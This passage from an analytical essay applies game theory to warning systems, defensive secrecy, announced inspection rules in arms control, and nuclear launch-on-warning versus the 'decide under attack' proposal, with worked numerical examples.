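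Many defenders would prefer to keep the rule secret, but whether secrecy helps depends on what else the opponent doesn't know. Earlier work suggests that a defender with no private information should disclose its defenses, as long as disclosure costs no more than hiding them. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) builds on that work with a model in which the defender has private information, such as how much it values the target or how well its defenses work. Some defenders in the model do better by hiding or misrepresenting their defenses, because they can pass for defenders that are less attractive to attack.

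When the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender did in the previous one, secrecy or deception helps the defender for at most one period. The attacker compares the defender's message with its behavior and recognizes the defender's type. Zhuang and colleagues find that deception can last longer if past defenses stay hidden.

A warning system's responses are often visible, so an opponent can use drills to learn the rule behind them. If a defender responds to 5% of drills, twenty drills would produce about one response. If it responds to 20%, they would produce about four, which is enough of a difference for a fair guess. At 0.05 units each, the twenty drills would reduce the opponent's payoff by 1 unit, as much as an unanswered attack would gain in the example, so only an opponent seeking a larger gain would have reason to probe.

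Silence can also reveal how often a defender answers alarms. A defender that answers most of them has good reason to say so, so an opponent may suspect that a defender who says nothing answers few.

Secrecy about evidence is easier to defend than secrecy about the rule. Zhuang and colleagues mention a model by Powell in which the defender knows which of its targets are vulnerable but ignores this when it allocates its defenses, so that the attacker learns nothing from the allocation. Raising readiness at random can also hide a secret source, such as the SIM cards in Gaza. If the Israeli army had raised its readiness on a random one night in ten, and the source had prompted an extra alert on one night in 1,000, only about 1% of the alerts Hamas saw would have come from the source, so the officers could have acted on the warning and revealed very little.

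### Announcing the rule

Inspectors who verify arms control agreements often take the opposite approach and tell the other side how they will inspect. In *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, Kilgour and Brams (1992) find that an inspector who moves first in this way can sometimes make compliance certain. When the inspector and the inspected state choose at the same time, none of the three possible equilibria does so.

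In the equilibrium of the alarm game, the defender loses about 0.011 units per period, mostly from the occasional attack. Committing to answer 12% of alarms, just above the attacker's break-even point, cuts the loss to 0.0012 units. Even if the defender answered every alarm, it would lose 0.01 units, slightly less than in equilibrium. A defender unsure of the attacker's payoffs can therefore announce a rate well above its estimate of the break-even point. Setting the rate too low is much worse, because at 10% the attacker would attack in every period.

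When the inspector announces the exact break-even inspection rate, the inspected side gains as much from violating as from complying. Von Stengel explains that it complies because, if it violated, the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make compliance strictly better. The announcement leaves the inspected side no worse off and the inspector better off. Von Stengel credits the idea to Maschler, who worked on it in the 1960s.

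In warning, the defender chooses a threshold for a noisy signal as well as a response rate. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, treat an inspector who announces a statistical test that will sometimes raise false alarms. Let $G$ be the violator's gain if the test misses the violation, $P$ its penalty if the test catches it, and $H$ the harm that a false alarm does to an innocent inspected party. The inspector should choose the test at which violating just stops being profitable:

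$$G\beta - P(1-\beta) = -H\alpha.$$

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9 and no harm from false alarms, the test can miss 90% of violations. On the sensor with four standard deviations of separation, that allows a threshold of about 5.28, which gives one false alarm in about fifteen million readings. The minimax rule produced three or four a day on the same sensor. The rates differ because the defender here assumes that the opponent wants to avoid getting caught.

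Catching only one attack in ten gives little protection if that assumption is wrong. A threshold of 4 catches half of all attacks with only one false alarm every three and a half years, so the defender can easily leave a margin for error.

The term $H\alpha$ matters when responses harm an opponent that has done nothing, as launching missiles would and mobilizing reserves mostly would not. An opponent that expects to be punished even if it commits no violation has less reason to hold back. If a false alarm brings the same penalty as a real violation, and 10% of quiet readings are false alarms, the test has to catch 19% of violations instead of 10%.

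The other side also has to believe the commitment. Defenders that relax after a reassuring check invite the other side to exploit the break. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector decide by a "roulette wheel" or similar device whose probabilities the other side can verify. Avenhaus and Okada note that international safeguards systems, which check that states aren't diverting nuclear material, do follow the principle of announcing procedures. Visible behavior undermines secrecy, but it helps here because an opponent can count responses over the years and see that the defender keeps its word.

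Leshem and Tabbach show in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* that an enforcer does not always benefit from committing in advance when enforcement can also repair the harm from a violation. An authority that waits can match its effort to the violations that occur. Some warning responses can also reduce harm after an attack begins, since moving people to shelter still helps after the first missiles land. The defender can keep most of the advantages of both commitment and flexibility by committing to a minimum rate of response and staying free to do more.

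### Making the prior matter less

Manipulating the prior has no effect if the defender would act the same way at the old estimate and the new one. With the imaginary missile sensor, if getting bombers ready is worthwhile at odds of one in 1,000, an alarm justifies it whenever the prior odds are above one in 9.9 million per hour. If launching requires odds of ten to one, an alarm justifies it only when the prior odds are above one in 990. An opponent can move the estimate anywhere between these two figures, a ten-thousandfold range, and the defender will still respond to every alarm by preparing the bombers and not launching.

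The defender can extend the lower end of the range by choosing first responses that use few resources and can be reversed. Dayan's extra brigade on the Golan in 1973 and starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 were both such responses. Besides using fuel and depriving people of sleep, these measures show an opponent how the defender reacts, and in a tense period they can look like preparations for an attack.

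Forces that can survive an attack raise the upper end of the range. If most of the missiles would survive a first strike, launching them early saves little. If the loss avoided by launching on warning shrinks to a tenth of what it was, the required odds rise from ten to one to a hundred to one, and a single alarm would not be sufficient in any crisis with prior odds below one in 99. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a Russian first strike. It adds that many Russian silos would be empty afterwards, so the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack. A country with a few dozen missiles in known places does not have such a survivable force, and building one takes many years.

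Falcone and colleagues also want to postpone the decision until there is proof. Since 1979, American policy has included the option of launching while an attack is under way, which leaves about 25 minutes to detect the missiles, assess the warning, brief the president and decide. They would replace this with "decide under attack", a policy that Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. A president who is unsure about a warning could order a strike that begins a few hours later, using submarines, any bombers that got airborne and any land-based missiles still intact. The president would cancel the order if the warning turned out to be false, and the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and the president had died.

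Waiting to decide weakens the influence of the prior because the later evidence is so strong. Suppose the detection of nuclear explosions on American soil multiplies the odds of an attack by a million, on top of the factor of 9,900 from the first alarm. The odds are then 9,900 to 1 if they started at one in a million, and 9.9 million to 1 if they started at one in 1,000. An adversary who shifted the prior by feigning calm or a crisis would therefore not change the decision. If there are no explosions, the president can wait. Explosions don't show who caused them, though, and a terrorist weapon could still be mistaken for another state's. Falcone and colleagues expect the extra time to help trace the origin.

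The policy also reduces the reward for tampering with the warning system. Falcone and colleagues distinguish a major nuclear power, which would more likely hide real missiles from the sensors, from a weaker state or terrorist group, which might insert false ones to start a war between others. The major power gains less from confusing a president who doesn't have to decide within minutes, and the weaker state or terrorist group needs its deception to last for hours.

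They concede that an adversary might deliver a convincing false signal across several systems, wait for the president to order a delayed strike, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. Winnefeld calls the remaining risk extremely remote because it would take a false warning, a launch order and a loss of command all at once. That reasoning holds for accidents, but an adversary could arrange for all three to happen together.

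In the thirty-day feigned crisis described earlier, the chance of a false alarm was 7%. If the president would order a strike on half of such alarms, immediate launch brings a 3.5% chance of a mistaken nuclear war. If cancellation fails by accident once in 10,000 times, delay reduces this chance to about 3.5 in a million. If an adversary can block one cancellation in ten, the chance is 0.35%, which is a tenth of the risk of immediate launch but still very high.

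Under Winnefeld's proposal, the strike goes ahead if nobody can reach the president. A stricter version would have the president give no order until weapons had landed. Losing contact could then not start a war by itself, but an attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing the president first, unless a successor could give the order. Winnefeld stresses that his proposal differs from the automatic "Dead Hand" system that Russia reportedly uses, because a president has to choose it, and that it works best if adversaries know about it.

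Winnefeld answers two other objections. The first is that bombers can already turn back after takeoff. He replies that they are a small part of the force, are rarely on alert, and might not survive or stay in contact. The second is that a delayed response makes land-based missiles pointless, since a first strike would destroy most of them. He would keep them as insurance against a technical failure elsewhere and for a president who is certain and wants to respond at once. But as long as the immediate option exists, a feigned crisis can still make a president wrongly certain enough to use it.

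Better software could shorten the time needed for checking. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American early-warning systems as semi-automated and expects that advances in AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But Falcone and colleagues warn that a system trained mainly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one, and that an operator who sees it correctly report "no attack" every day may trust it more than its record on real attacks justifies. A delay of hours gives people time to find such an error if they can still look at the raw sensor data.
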